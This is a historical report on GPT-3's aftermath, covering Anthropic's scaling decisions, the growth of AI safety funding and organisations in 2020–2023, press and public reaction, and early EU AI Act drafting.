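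The argument that safety research needs large models is good for only some of that research. Researchers cannot use a model with one billion parameters to study a change that appears suddenly at a hundred billion. But when Anthropic listed its achievements in 2022, the progress it reported in working out the internal mathematics of language models was on small models. Amodei also told the Future of Life Institute that universities could do some safety research with little or no access to large models.

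He also accepted that Anthropic could do harm by pushing too hard. He said it should stay reasonably close to the leading models without "racing ahead" or building ones "way bigger than other orgs are building". Anthropic more or less kept to this until ChatGPT came out. It trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. By then, several laboratories had models larger than GPT-3, and DeepMind had started training Gopher before the founders left OpenAI. Anthropic had no product in those two years, so any effect it had on the race came through its research and hiring.

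The company became less cautious in 2023. It released Claude in March, explaining that the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed. In April, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had told investors in a presentation that it planned to build a model ten times more capable than the most powerful AI of the day. Training it would take around 10²⁵ operations, about 32 times as many as GPT-3 and four times as many as PaLM, and Anthropic expected to spend a billion dollars over 18 months. That plan is hard to reconcile with what Amodei had said a year earlier. He could answer that competitors would have models of that size by the time Anthropic's was ready, but any laboratory in a race could use that argument to justify building a larger model.

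The founders' earlier work at OpenAI probably did more to speed up AI development, though people disagree about how much. Rethink Priorities estimates that without GPT-3, someone else would have made the same discovery about six months later. Hao doubts that the scaling race was inevitable, because even in Silicon Valley other companies did not spend unlimited money on scaling until after ChatGPT. Hao is right about the spending, but at least nine other models of GPT-3's class existed by May 2022, so someone else would probably have made the basic discovery before long.

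Paul Christiano, who worked with Amodei at OpenAI, has defended early scaling with a version of the overhang argument. If people had built large models later, cheaper and more plentiful chips would have let them scale up much more abruptly, leaving less time to adapt. Christiano thinks early scaling did make progress more gradual, and guesses that this benefit outweighs all the extra safety work that slower progress would have allowed. Critics reply that early scaling also increased the hardware available for later scaling, because Microsoft built data centres for OpenAI and Nvidia made more chips to fill them.

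Anthropic is now a competitor, and *Inside Anthropic* (2026), a Bloomberg documentary, puts its value at nearly a trillion dollars. In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei puts the chance of civilisational collapse at 10–25% and maintains that Anthropic's actions lower it more than they raise it. He therefore accepts part of the critics' case, that the company adds some risk. Whether it adds more than it removes depends on what OpenAI, Google and the others would have done if Anthropic had never existed.

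## Did money and staff for AI safety grow after GPT-3?

Anthropic found its first investors within a year of the GPT-3 paper. Little changed elsewhere in AI safety in 2020, but funding and the number of groups grew quickly in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT. GPT-3 probably explains part of that growth, most clearly the new grants for research on similar systems. Much of the rest came from a cryptocurrency boom and the largest funder's plan to give more to every cause it supported.

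### What the funders gave

The table shows Open Philanthropy's main AI grants alongside other funders' grants and the number of new groups. The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations and makes small grants, typically about $25,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn.

| Year | Open Philanthropy's main AI grants | Other funders | New technical groups | New policy groups |
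|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Doctoral fellowships | Long-Term Future Fund, small grants | 2 | 4 |
| 2019 | CSET, $55 million; fellowships, $2.3 million | Survival and Flourishing Fund starts giving | 0 | 3 |
| 2020 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute, $7.7 million; fellowships, $2.3 million | Survival and Flourishing Fund, a few million dollars | 3 | 2 |
| 2021 | CSET, about $39 million; Center for Human-Compatible AI, $11 million; Redwood Research; fellowships, $1 million | Cryptocurrency gifts to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute ($19.6 million) and the Future of Life Institute ($665 million) | 9 | 2 |
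| 2022 | About $72 million in all, including $14.5 million for deep learning projects, $13.3 million to MIT and $10.7 million to Redwood Research | FTX Future Fund, about $32 million; Survival and Flourishing Fund, about $7 million | 14 | 4 |
| 2023 | About $43 million, not counting policy work and tests of AI models | Survival and Flourishing Fund, about $30 million; Long-Term Future Fund, about $4 million | 10 | 7 |

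A few very large grants make the yearly amounts misleading. In January 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to Georgetown University for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a new think tank on technology and national security. The grant was meant to last five years but counts entirely towards 2019, so funding appears to collapse in 2020. CSET got about $39 million more in August 2021. This makes the 2021 total look like a response to GPT-3, although much of the money went to a policy group that predated the model.

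The largest grant of 2020 went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute before OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. The institute was known for mathematical theory about how an ideal reasoner should behave and did little work with language models.

Even the year of a grant can be unclear. Karnofsky and Berger's *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* lists a major grant to MIT for research on trends in AI and computing among its 2021 highlights. Open Philanthropy's database dates what looks like the same grant, for $13.3 million, to March 2022.

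With the right labels, Open Philanthropy's 47 largest AI grants of 2022 add up to about $72 million, well over twice what the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX gave to AI that year. A reader of *Historical EA funding data* (2022), a collection of figures on effective altruist giving, calculated instead that FTX's fund had given ten times as much as Open Philanthropy. The reader missed the MIT grant because Open Philanthropy's downloadable file shows only one label per grant, and this one was filed under "Longtermism", a broader heading for work on the far future.

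### Looking for GPT-3 in the yearly totals

A straight line fitted to Open Philanthropy's yearly AI giving from 2015 to 2021, adjusted for inflation, rises by about $9.3 million a year, with a p-value of 0.11. If giving had no real trend, random variation would still produce a slope at least this steep, upwards or downwards, about 11% of the time. Researchers usually want that figure to be below 5%.

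Seven yearly totals are too few to establish a clear trend. They typically differ from the fitted line by about $26 million, nearly three times the line's yearly rise. The 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from a fall of about $3 million a year to a rise of about $22 million, so the totals are consistent with either rapid growth or no growth.

The slope also depends heavily on CSET. With 2018 as the middle year, the formula is

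slope = sum of (year − 2018) × (total for that year) / 28

A dollar given in 2021 therefore raises the slope three times as much as a dollar given in 2019. The two CSET grants contribute

(1 × $55 million + 3 × $39 million) / 28 ≈ $6.1 million

or about two-thirds of the yearly rise. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 pulls the other way, but only by about $1 million.

Even a clear upward slope would not be evidence that GPT-3 caused the growth, because growth that began in 2015 would produce one too. Detecting a change in 2020 takes several years of data before and after it, and this series has only one full year after the paper. Grant sizes don't help either, because the average shows no trend across 107 AI grants (p = 0.54) and a few very large grants account for most of the money.

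Funding is easier to compare for a programme that ran every year. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists the funding for each class of doctoral students: $2.3 million in 2019 and in 2020, $1 million in 2021 and $1.8 million in 2022. The first class after GPT-3 received less than half as much as the one before, though the programme would have been easy to expand if GPT-3 had made Open Philanthropy want many more AI researchers quickly.

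Better evidence of growth comes from Ajeya Cotra, who took over Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants in late 2022. In *New roles on my team* (2023), Cotra estimates that these grants came to about $25 million in 2022 and calls that "considerably larger" than in the several years before. The estimate leaves out policy groups, so grants to CSET do not distort it.

### Money for research on deep learning

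Two awards add up to almost exactly Cotra's $25 million. In August 2022, Open Philanthropy gave $10.7 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit founded in 2021 that does experiments on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. Open Philanthropy had already made a major grant to Redwood in 2021.

The other award funded a programme for researchers working on deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that produced GPT-3. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* gives the total as $14,459,002 and lists 24 recipients, most of them at universities. Seven received money for work on truthful and honest AI, and seven for better ways of training models on human feedback. Others studied what happens inside neural networks, or how to measure and forecast risks.

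This is the clearest sign of GPT-3's influence on grants. Honesty becomes a concern only once an AI system uses language, and one of GPT-3's obvious faults was that it made false statements fluently. Several recipients, including Samuel Bowman of New York University and Dan Klein of Berkeley, specialised in natural language processing, where most researchers still doubted that scaling would be enough. The programme also produced new research groups or helped them grow. Four recipients lead groups started in 2021 or 2022.

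Still, the award notice does not mention GPT-3, and a funder worried about AI might have moved towards deep learning anyway, since it had been the leading approach for years. GPT-3 made the move more urgent because it suggested that dangerous systems might come from enlarging existing networks rather than from some unknown design.

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024) gives a much higher figure for 2022, $62.1 million. The figure covers everything except policy work and tests of AI models, so it includes training programmes and the MIT grant. The analyst classified most grants by name alone and warns of errors, but used the same method each year. By this count, the total fell to $43.4 million in 2023, although ChatGPT had drawn far more people to the subject by then.

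Open Philanthropy was also increasing its giving across all causes, from malaria nets to farm animal welfare. Karnofsky and Berger reported that it made over $400 million in grants in 2021 and planned to roughly double that amount in 2022 and triple it by 2025. Open Philanthropy later reported that its yearly giving had nearly doubled in two years, to more than $750 million.

Such a plan could have doubled the AI grants without anyone changing their mind about AI, but the grants grew by less than that. The three largest AI grants of 2021 whose size is listed in the table totaled more than $50 million, so the $72 million in 2022 was well short of double. The kind of AI research that Open Philanthropy funded did change after GPT-3, but there is little sign that AI's share of its giving grew.

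### Cryptocurrency and the FTX Future Fund

Cryptocurrency prices soared in 2021, and some people who got rich from them donated to AI safety. An anonymous donor gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute $15.6 million, and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it $4 million. Together, these gifts were two and a half times the institute's large 2020 grant from Open Philanthropy.

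In 2021, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI and other large-scale dangers, received a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million, about nine times Open Philanthropy's AI grants in 2022. The donation shouldn't all be counted as safety spending for 2021, because a nonprofit spends a gift of that size over many years and the institute also had other causes. The full amount would be much larger than any other figure in the table.

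The donors may well have heard of GPT-3, but they could give this much only because their coins had risen in price. If prices had risen a few years earlier or later, the gifts would have come at a different time.

In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried started the FTX Future Fund with money from the exchange. By the end of June it had made 76 AI grants worth about $20 million, according to *Historical EA funding data*. The total reached about $32 million by August. A mathematician at Cornell University got $1.5 million for theoretical work on alignment, and one person got $50,000 for six months of safety research.

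The largest of these grants, $5 million, went to the nonprofit Ought to build a research assistant that ran on a language model. The money came from cryptocurrency, but some of it paid for work that made sense only after GPT-3.

Tallinn's fund was smaller. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* (2023) puts the fund's 2022 AI safety grants at about $7 million, including $2.2 million to the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded, and $1.3 million to Redwood.

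Funding for AI safety probably at least doubled between 2020 and 2022. The philosopher Toby Ord had estimated that the world would spend between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. Open Philanthropy, FTX and Tallinn's fund together gave around $110 million in 2022. The two figures cover slightly different things, and the later one includes grants meant to last several years. FTX provided more than a quarter of the 2022 money and was bankrupt by the end of that year.

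### Does Anthropic's money count?

Anthropic raised $704 million in its first two rounds, more than six times what the three funders gave in 2022. The team that built GPT-3 raised this money, so if all of it counts as AI safety funding, GPT-3 caused the field's largest funding increase up to then.

But investors bought shares in a company, and most of the money was for computing power. A stricter method counts only what the company spends on its safety staff. By one rough estimate, made when Anthropic had 164 employees, 10 to 40 of them worked on safety, at a cost of $6 million to $32 million a year. The same method gives a combined total of about $32 million a year for Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and the London company Conjecture, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

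The stricter method better measures how much safety work the world was getting, but its figure is probably too low. It sets the cost of each employee at about twice their salary, which may not cover the computing power that safety researchers at a large laboratory use. Even so, safety research at Anthropic probably cost at most tens of millions of dollars a year, which made the company one large contributor among several.

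### New groups

The counts of new groups come from a list of AI safety organisations compiled in September 2025. The list contains 70 technical entries, one of them a duplicate, and 45 groups that work on policy, public campaigns or forecasting. Here, "groups" includes companies, university research teams, training programmes, a shared office and a few people working alone.

The number of technical AI safety groups rose soon after GPT-3. The list has 13 at the end of 2019 and 39 at the end of 2022. The number grew by 23% in 2020, 56% in both 2021 and 2022, and 26% in 2023. Growth averaged about 24% a year from 2010 to 2025, so the rate in 2021 and 2022, the two full years between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, was more than twice the average.

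Some of these groups, such as Anthropic and EleutherAI, came directly out of GPT-3. Seven of the 26 technical groups that began between 2020 and 2022 are listed under the safety of large language models. That label describes their work in 2025, and some may have started with different work.

Other groups depended more on the new funding. Six of the 14 new groups in 2022 were university research teams or student groups, and Open Philanthropy funded at least two of them. Generous funding also lets people turn an informal project into an organisation with a name and a founding date, even if they would have done much of the same work anyway.

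By contrast, only two policy groups started in 2020, two in 2021 and four in 2022, the same number as in 2018. Seven started in 2023 and 11 in 2024, including government bodies set up after ChatGPT. Apparently, GPT-3 was enough to prompt people to start doing technical research, but most of those who wanted to influence governments waited until governments were interested.

The list probably omits many groups that closed before 2025, which makes growth look faster than it was. Its compiler was looking for groups that existed in 2025, and only three of the technical groups listed had closed by then. Ought, which received FTX's largest AI grant, is not on the list.

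Founding dates are also approximate. The list dates the French nonprofit SaferAI to 2023, but Tallinn's fund gave it $214,000 in 2022. The list also treats METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, as new in 2023, although it began as a team within the Alignment Research Center. The rise in technical groups would remain even if a few dates were wrong by a year, because 23 groups began in 2021 and 2022, compared with five in the three years before.

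### How many people?

The AI safety workforce grew from an estimated 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 to about 1,100 by 2025. Technical safety research roughly doubled, from about 300 to 600, while other AI safety work grew about fivefold, from 100 to 500. The faster growth in other work fits the late start of the policy groups.

Nobody has published a comparable estimate for 2020, and the 2025 list is a poor substitute. It gives each organisation a single headcount, and the curve for earlier years assumes that every group had that many people from the day it opened. By that method, DeepMind had 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year three founders started the company, and Anthropic had 40 in 2021, though its entire staff was only about 40 the following spring.

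The method gives a total of about 150 people across all the technical groups at the end of 2020 and between 370 and 400 at the end of 2022, depending on which of two headcounts for the duplicated group is right. The estimate made in 2022 was about 300. Part of the gap comes from groups that the older estimate missed, but part must come from counting people before they were hired.

The curve is therefore almost useless for estimating how many people joined because of GPT-3. It jumps when a group that later became large is founded, but it doesn't count hiring by existing groups, so it would not have moved even if OpenAI had tripled its safety team in 2021.

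Counting only staff at known safety organisations also misses people. Someone at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical safety staff at about 18, not the 10 on the list. The same person noted that the list left out many Chinese groups and university researchers who work on safety without calling it that. The list also overcounts in places. It includes 25 people at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but an employee there thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work dealt with the most advanced AI.

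The estimate of about 400 people working on AI safety in 2022 is the most useful of these numbers because it was made at the time. The field was small. For comparison, Google's PaLM paper alone had 67 authors.

### Could the funders have done more?

Open Philanthropy had more money than it gave to AI safety, partly because it was short of people to choose the grants. Cotra describes a technical safety team of three in about 2020 and 2021, plus Asya Bergal, who worked on it half-time. All three full members left during 2021. Nick Beckstead, who had led the team, went on to run the FTX Future Fund, and Catherine Olsson joined Anthropic, both new organisations that were part of the same boom.

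For a while, nobody was in charge of Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants. Karnofsky handled the largest, including those to Redwood, and Bergal handled smaller ones such as the doctoral fellowships. Both then moved on to other work. When Cotra started making grants in the autumn of 2022, she was the only person there working mainly on technical safety grants.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Its fund closed, and many people who had received money after 11 August had to return it to the bankrupt company. Others had hired staff or left jobs because the fund had promised them money it could no longer pay. Open Philanthropy invited those whose work matched its interests to apply for replacement money. The AI applications went to Cotra, who soon worked on them full-time and did not return to normal grantmaking until late January 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November,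 so the field's largest funder spent the first two months of the new public interest in AI dealing with the effects of FTX's collapse.

Cotra wrote in October 2023 that with more staff the technical grants could "pretty readily double or more", but this was in a recruitment post, where she had a reason to stress the shortage. Her figures also complicate the argument, since the team gave more money with fewer people in 2022 and 2023 than in earlier years. One person can approve a $10.7 million grant to an organisation the funder already knows. Finding new researchers, judging unfamiliar ideas and encouraging people to start projects takes far more time, so a small team will tend to miss groups that are not yet known.

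Another possibility is that there were too few good projects. Favaloro, who later set up a technical grantmaking team at Open Philanthropy, wrote that colleagues who tried to find out what they were missing were surprised by "how few excellent, shovel-ready" technical grants turned up. Results from 2022 suggest that this was only partly true. Open Philanthropy found at least 24 recipients when it asked for deep learning projects, and FTX found 76 AI projects in about four months. But FTX made decisions very quickly, and its fund closed too soon for anyone to see how well most of its choices would turn out.

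In policy, funders had trouble knowing what to pay for. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), published about half a year after the GPT-3 paper, asks whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce the chance of catastrophe or instead give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. A funder who can't answer questions like that has good reason to fund research and wait, but then few experienced policy groups exist when governments suddenly want advice.

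In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Open Philanthropy's head, Alexander Berger, calls the organisation's rate of spending on technical safety "too slow", even at roughly $50 million in 2024. He says this was because qualified senior people were hard to hire and earlier technical grants had produced disappointing results. He also thinks his colleagues did not revise their view of such grants fast enough as better AI models made the research more useful.

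Berger was writing about a longer period than the two and a half years after GPT-3, but the same reasoning applies to those years. Before 2020, safety researchers had few systems on which to test their ideas, so modest results were a fair reason to keep grants small. With GPT-3, researchers could study how a capable language model misleads people or misreads instructions. Open Philanthropy did not start its first large programme for such work until 2022, two years after the GPT-3 paper.

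Funding has since grown far beyond those levels. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists $400 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) for 2025 and $1 billion for 2026. The 2026 figure is about 14 times what Open Philanthropy gave to AI in 2022.

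## How much attention did GPT-3 get from the press, the public and governments?

GPT-3 was a big story in the technology press for a few weeks in the summer of 2020, and newspapers returned to it occasionally over the next two years. Most of the public probably never heard of it. Journalists who wrote about its dangers usually focused on biased text, disinformation or lost jobs. Governments published long AI plans in 2021 and 2022 that contained very little about language models. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, attention rose sharply on almost every available measure.

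### The summer of 2020

Coverage of GPT-3 increased sharply with API users' demonstrations in mid-July. Willison (2020), in *Tempering Expectations for GPT-3 and OpenAI's API*, noted that GPT-3 was producing "some ridiculously cool demos". The web developer Sharif Shameem used it to turn requests such as "a button that looks like a watermelon" into web-page layouts. Other people had it write songs, guitar tabs and a story about Twitter in the style of the Victorian humorist Jerome K. Jerome. The veteran games programmer John Carmack felt "a slight shiver" on learning that it could sort of write code, according to *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*, an article in MIT Technology Review that month.

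Sam Altman tried to temper the excitement, tweeting that the "GPT-3 hype is way too much" and that the model had serious weaknesses and sometimes made "very silly mistakes". In the same tweet he said that AI was going to change the world and that GPT-3 was only an early glimpse.

Journalists often quoted the first part of Altman's remark. Mind Matters (2020) describes an article in The Independent that called GPT-3 "mind-blowing" in its headline, said it could prescribe medicine, and then quoted Altman as a correction. Synced (2020) used the remark similarly after listing applications that included a recipe creator and a comedy sketch writer. Rao, in *GPT-3 and a Typology of Hype*, recalls that many researchers were using "GPT-3" and "hype" in the same tweet to keep expectations down.

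Altman was right about GPT-3 itself. But this led to a standard kind of article, which gave a few astonishing examples and then a few stupid mistakes. That left little room to discuss what a much larger model would do, the question that interested Gwern and Andy Jones.

It is unclear how many people heard about GPT-3. MIT Technology Review wrote that "hundreds of media outlets" had covered it, while Rao says only that it went viral "at least in Tech Twitter". Both could be true, since many outlets can cover a story that few people outside the industry read. The timing may also have limited attention, as one study of four American and British outlets found that their reporting on AI had been declining since 2018.

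### The dangers journalists described

The New York Times columnist Farhad Manjoo wrote one of the more worried pieces of July 2020, which Gulf News' *Artificial intelligence* reprinted. Manjoo called GPT-3 "at once amazing, spooky, humbling and more than a little terrifying", and feared that people might no longer be able to tell human writing from machine writing. Manjoo repeated the GPT-3 paper's list of possible misuses, including spam, phishing and fraudulent essays, and also mentioned bias and the prospect of losing a columnist's job. Manjoo thought OpenAI's precautions "may be enough for now". MIT Technology Review's July article raised similar concerns about hateful language, misinformation bots and children cheating on their homework.

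The New York Times' news desk followed in November 2020 with *Meet GPT-3. It Has Learned to Code (and Blog and Argue)*, a long report based on interviews with users, outside researchers and OpenAI staff. It covered toxic language at length and quoted experts who expected language models to help spread disinformation. It also reported that about 26,000 people had read the machine-written blog posts in Liam Porr's experiment, and that only a few suspected a machine had written them.

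The New York Times reported that Jerome Pesenti, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, had called GPT-3 "unsafe" because of the sexist and racist text it produced when asked about women, Black people, Jews or the Holocaust. People in AI safety used nearly the same word for the danger of losing control of a much more capable system. A newspaper reader in 2020 could have followed an argument about whether GPT-3 was safe without coming across that second meaning.

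These articles are a reasonable guide to what a general reader was likely to see, because they appeared in widely read publications and covered the technology seriously. But there are too few of them to show how often catastrophe came up across hundreds of outlets.

### The Guardian's robot essay

One of the most popular GPT-3 articles of the year used the idea of AI catastrophe as a gimmick. The Guardian published the opinion piece on 8 September 2020 under the headline "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" Readers shared it more than 46,000 times.

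The headline was misleading. Amana Fontanella-Khan, the opinion editor of Guardian US, worked with Porr, who asked GPT-3 for about 500 words on "why humans have nothing to fear from AI". They also supplied an opening paragraph. Porr generated eight essays from this prompt, and Fontanella-Khan joined the parts she found most thought-provoking. The Guardian disclosed this process in a note under the article but did not publish the eight originals.

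Critics objected to the *Guardian* essay within hours. The Next Web's *The Guardian's GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020) quotes the science writer Martin Robbins, who compared the exercise to pasting together lines from spam emails and claiming that the spammers had written *Hamlet*. Mind Matters argued that the essay's most impressive feature was its coherent narrative, which the human editors had shaped.

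In an interview with Tobitt (2020), *Guardian opinion editor was 'blown away' by AI-written comment piece*, Fontanella-Khan replied that she had treated GPT-3 like any other contributor, cutting the draft and keeping its best arguments. That fairly describes how opinion pages work, but it is a poor defence of this article. The whole point here was to find out whether the author could write a coherent page, and nobody reads an ordinary column for that reason.

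Some of the essay's most memorable lines came from the prompt rather than from GPT-3, including Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could "spell the end of the human race" and the sentence "I am here to convince you not to worry." The following year, Smith quoted both in California Magazine as the words of "the robotic author".

Further down, the essay predicted that AI would not be able to avoid destroying humankind, because people would program it to pursue "misguided human goals". This is quite close to what safety researchers fear. But GPT-3 had no insight into its own future, and readers had good reason to take the line as a joke or a glitch. Charlie Beckett, who studies journalism and AI at the London School of Economics, told Tobitt that the headline relied on the "tired cliché of 'scary robots'". That cliché made it harder to raise the subject seriously.

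### More serious exceptions

Before ChatGPT, a few people discussed the risk of losing control of AI in front of large audiences. Stuart Russell, who founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, made it a main theme of the BBC's Reith Lectures in late 2021. In June 2022, newspapers around the world reported Blake Lemoine's belief that Google's LaMDA was sentient. That story was about whether a chatbot had feelings, not whether people could control a more capable one, but it introduced many readers to language models.

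In April 2022 The New York Times ran a very long article on GPT-3 by Steven Johnson, which Picciano (2022) excerpted on an education blog in *Artificial Intelligence Is Mastering Language!*. Johnson explained that OpenAI's founders had met in 2015 amid warnings from Hawking and the philosopher Nick Bostrom that advanced AI might destroy humanity, but the dangers he described in GPT-3 itself were mostly familiar ones: bias, misinformation, lost jobs and too much power for a few companies. He reported that about a fifth of OpenAI's staff worked full time on "safety" and "alignment", and described the work as checking what customers did with the software and building tools against toxic speech and misinformation.

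### Attention before and after ChatGPT

| Measure | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| American searches for OpenAI | Usually fewer than for Blockbuster Video | About 15 times as many, similar to Samsung |
| Worldwide searches about AI | Similar to dinosaurs for most of a decade | Similar to birds |
| Articles mentioning AI on 18 large news sites | 132 a month, June to November 2022 | 842 a month, December 2022 to May 2023 |
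| Share of those articles with language about danger | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| People using the model directly | A few hundred developers in July 2020, tens of thousands by March 2021 | 100 million users in January 2023 |
| Americans more concerned than excited about AI | 37% in November 2021 | 52% in summer 2023 |

The search comparisons come from Stewart's *How popular is ChatGPT?* (2023). Google publishes only relative search volumes, so Stewart compared AI with unrelated subjects to give a sense of scale. In most years after Blockbuster closed in 2014, more Americans searched for it than for OpenAI. The burst of interest in GPT-3 evidently did not make OpenAI widely known.

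ChatGPT does not account for all of the later tripling in searches about AI. Stewart dates the rise from the summer of 2022, when OpenAI opened its image generator, DALL-E 2, to more users. Searches about AI alignment roughly quadrupled in the two years to February 2023, when they were about as common as searches about colonising the moon, but Stewart could not tell whether ChatGPT or DALL-E 2 had affected them. This fits the growth in technical safety groups in 2021 and 2022, since a specialist subject can grow quickly without the public noticing.

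The user figures for GPT-3 and ChatGPT are not directly comparable. The early GPT-3 figures count developers and leave out everyone who used the 300 or so apps they built, while ChatGPT's figure counts ordinary users. The 100 million figure in Chow (2023) is an outside estimate from the web-traffic company Similarweb. According to Korzekwa's *How popular is ChatGPT?* (2023), the claim that ChatGPT gained a million users in under a week seems to come from a single tweet by Altman. Korzekwa also doubts the common claim that ChatGPT grew faster than any earlier product, and thinks the game Pokémon GO grew faster. These caveats don't account for the gap between GPT-3's tens of thousands of developers and ChatGPT's 100 million users.

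### What changed in the news

The article counts come from Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*. They collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, covering the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months after. Their abstract says attention rose tenfold, but the monthly averages give a smaller increase:

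842 / 132 ≈ 6.4

Their baseline is June to November 2022, when image generators were already in the news, so a comparison with the autumn of 2020 might show a bigger jump. But their method could have exaggerated the jump by missing earlier articles. They found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, and left out sites with a paywall, including The New York Times, one of the newspapers that had covered GPT-3 most fully. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles in the collection came from the first six months.

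Software labelled the situations described in each sentence that mentioned AI, such as a warning or a risk. The share of articles with at least one danger label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Some of that increase may have come from articles mentioning AI more often (11.8 times on average, up from 8.8), which gave each one more chances to contain a danger label. But danger labels also rose from 1.76% to 2.19% of all labels, so the language became somewhat darker.

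Combining the two changes gives the growth in the number of articles that touched on danger:

- Before: 132 × 0.377 ≈ 50 articles a month
- After: 842 × 0.448 ≈ 377 articles a month

That is an increase of about 7.5 times in these sites' coverage of AI risk, and nearly all of it came from the greater volume of AI news in 2023.

The tone of the sentences about danger changed more. Two people each read 400 of them, half from before the release and half from after. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other got 31% and 67.5%. In the earlier sentences, AI was often neutral or a protection against some danger. Much of the increase came from sentences about specific misuses such as fraud. The share describing a vague threat from AI in general also roughly doubled, to between 28% and 31%. Some of those sentences must refer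 to loss of control, but the study does not count them separately.

*Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) counts 748 headlines about ChatGPT and AI in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's launch, and 2,716 in February 2023, by which time Microsoft had put the technology into its search engine. By contrast, searches for GPT-3 had peaked within about a week of the first popular demonstrations.

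Newspapers also began to print warnings of apocalypse regularly. *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026) examined company websites, statements by well-known technology figures and New York Times articles from November 2022 to August 2024, and identified talk of apocalypse or salvation as one of four main ingredients of the chatbot hype. Bareis considers such talk largely opportunistic, though that may be unfair to the people issuing the warnings.

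### What the public thought

Pew Research Center (2026) has been asking Americans since November 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both.

| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
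| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern barely moved between the first two surveys, a period when OpenAI opened its API to everyone, image generators became popular and the LaMDA story broke. The second survey ran from 12 to 18 December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT came out, and Pew Research Center (2023) described the results as about the same as the year before. Less than eight months later, concern had risen by 14 points, and it has hardly changed since.

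Pew first asked the question 18 months after the GPT-3 paper, so its surveys could not have detected an earlier rise in 2020. Such a rise seems unlikely, given how few people were looking up the company. The 2021 survey also worded the question slightly differently, describing AI as "computer programs" that learn human tasks. This probably matters little for a comparison with 2023, because the big jump came between two surveys with identical wording.

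Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) also found that 33% of people had heard "a lot" about AI, up from 26% in December. But greater awareness alone cannot explain the rise in concern. In December, 31% of people who had heard a lot were mostly concerned, compared with 39% of those who had heard a little, so people moving from the second group to the first should have lowered concern slightly. Instead, concern rose by 16 points among those who had heard a lot and 19 points among those who had heard a little. What people were hearing, or their own experience of chatbots, had changed their minds.

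The question is a weak measure of worry about catastrophe, since people can be concerned about AI in daily life for other reasons, such as their privacy or their job. Pew's write-up of the 2023 survey discusses privacy, health care and online shopping but does not cover loss of control.

News coverage may also have had less influence on opinion than its volume suggests. *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,056 Dutch news articles about ChatGPT from January to October 2023 with repeated surveys of the Dutch public. People quickly became aware of ChatGPT, but there was no clear sign of a panic in the press or among the public, and seeing more coverage did not change people's views of ChatGPT's effect on society. The Netherlands may differ from the United States, and ten months is a short period. Still, the study is a reason not to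 assume that more newspaper coverage of GPT-3 would have alarmed the public.

### What governments wrote in 2021 and 2022

The European Commission proposed its AI Act on 21 April 2021, eleven months after the GPT-3 paper. The draft regulated AI systems according to their intended use. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict rules for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. It would also require companies to tell people when they were talking to a chatbot.

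This approach suited software with one purpose, but GPT-3 had many uses, from sorting job applications to writing poems. A firm that sold a recruitment tool built on GPT-3 would clearly have had to follow the strict rules. The draft did not settle what obligations OpenAI would have as the supplier of the underlying model.

EU governments noticed before ChatGPT's release that the draft AI Act did not address "general purpose" AI. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing their negotiations, proposed a new article to confirm that supplying such a system did not by itself bring a company under the Act. France, the next chair, instead proposed duties in the first half of 2022 for suppliers whose systems customers might put to high-risk uses. The governments adopted a version of France's proposal on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, but had done almost all the work before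 it. Under that version, suppliers could avoid the duties by excluding every high-risk use in their instructions.

These amendments are the best evidence that legislators had begun to think about models like GPT-3, but they still dealt with harm from particular uses. Negotiators only later added special duties for the most powerful models based on what the models themselves might be able to do. The final Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, far more than GPT-3 required.

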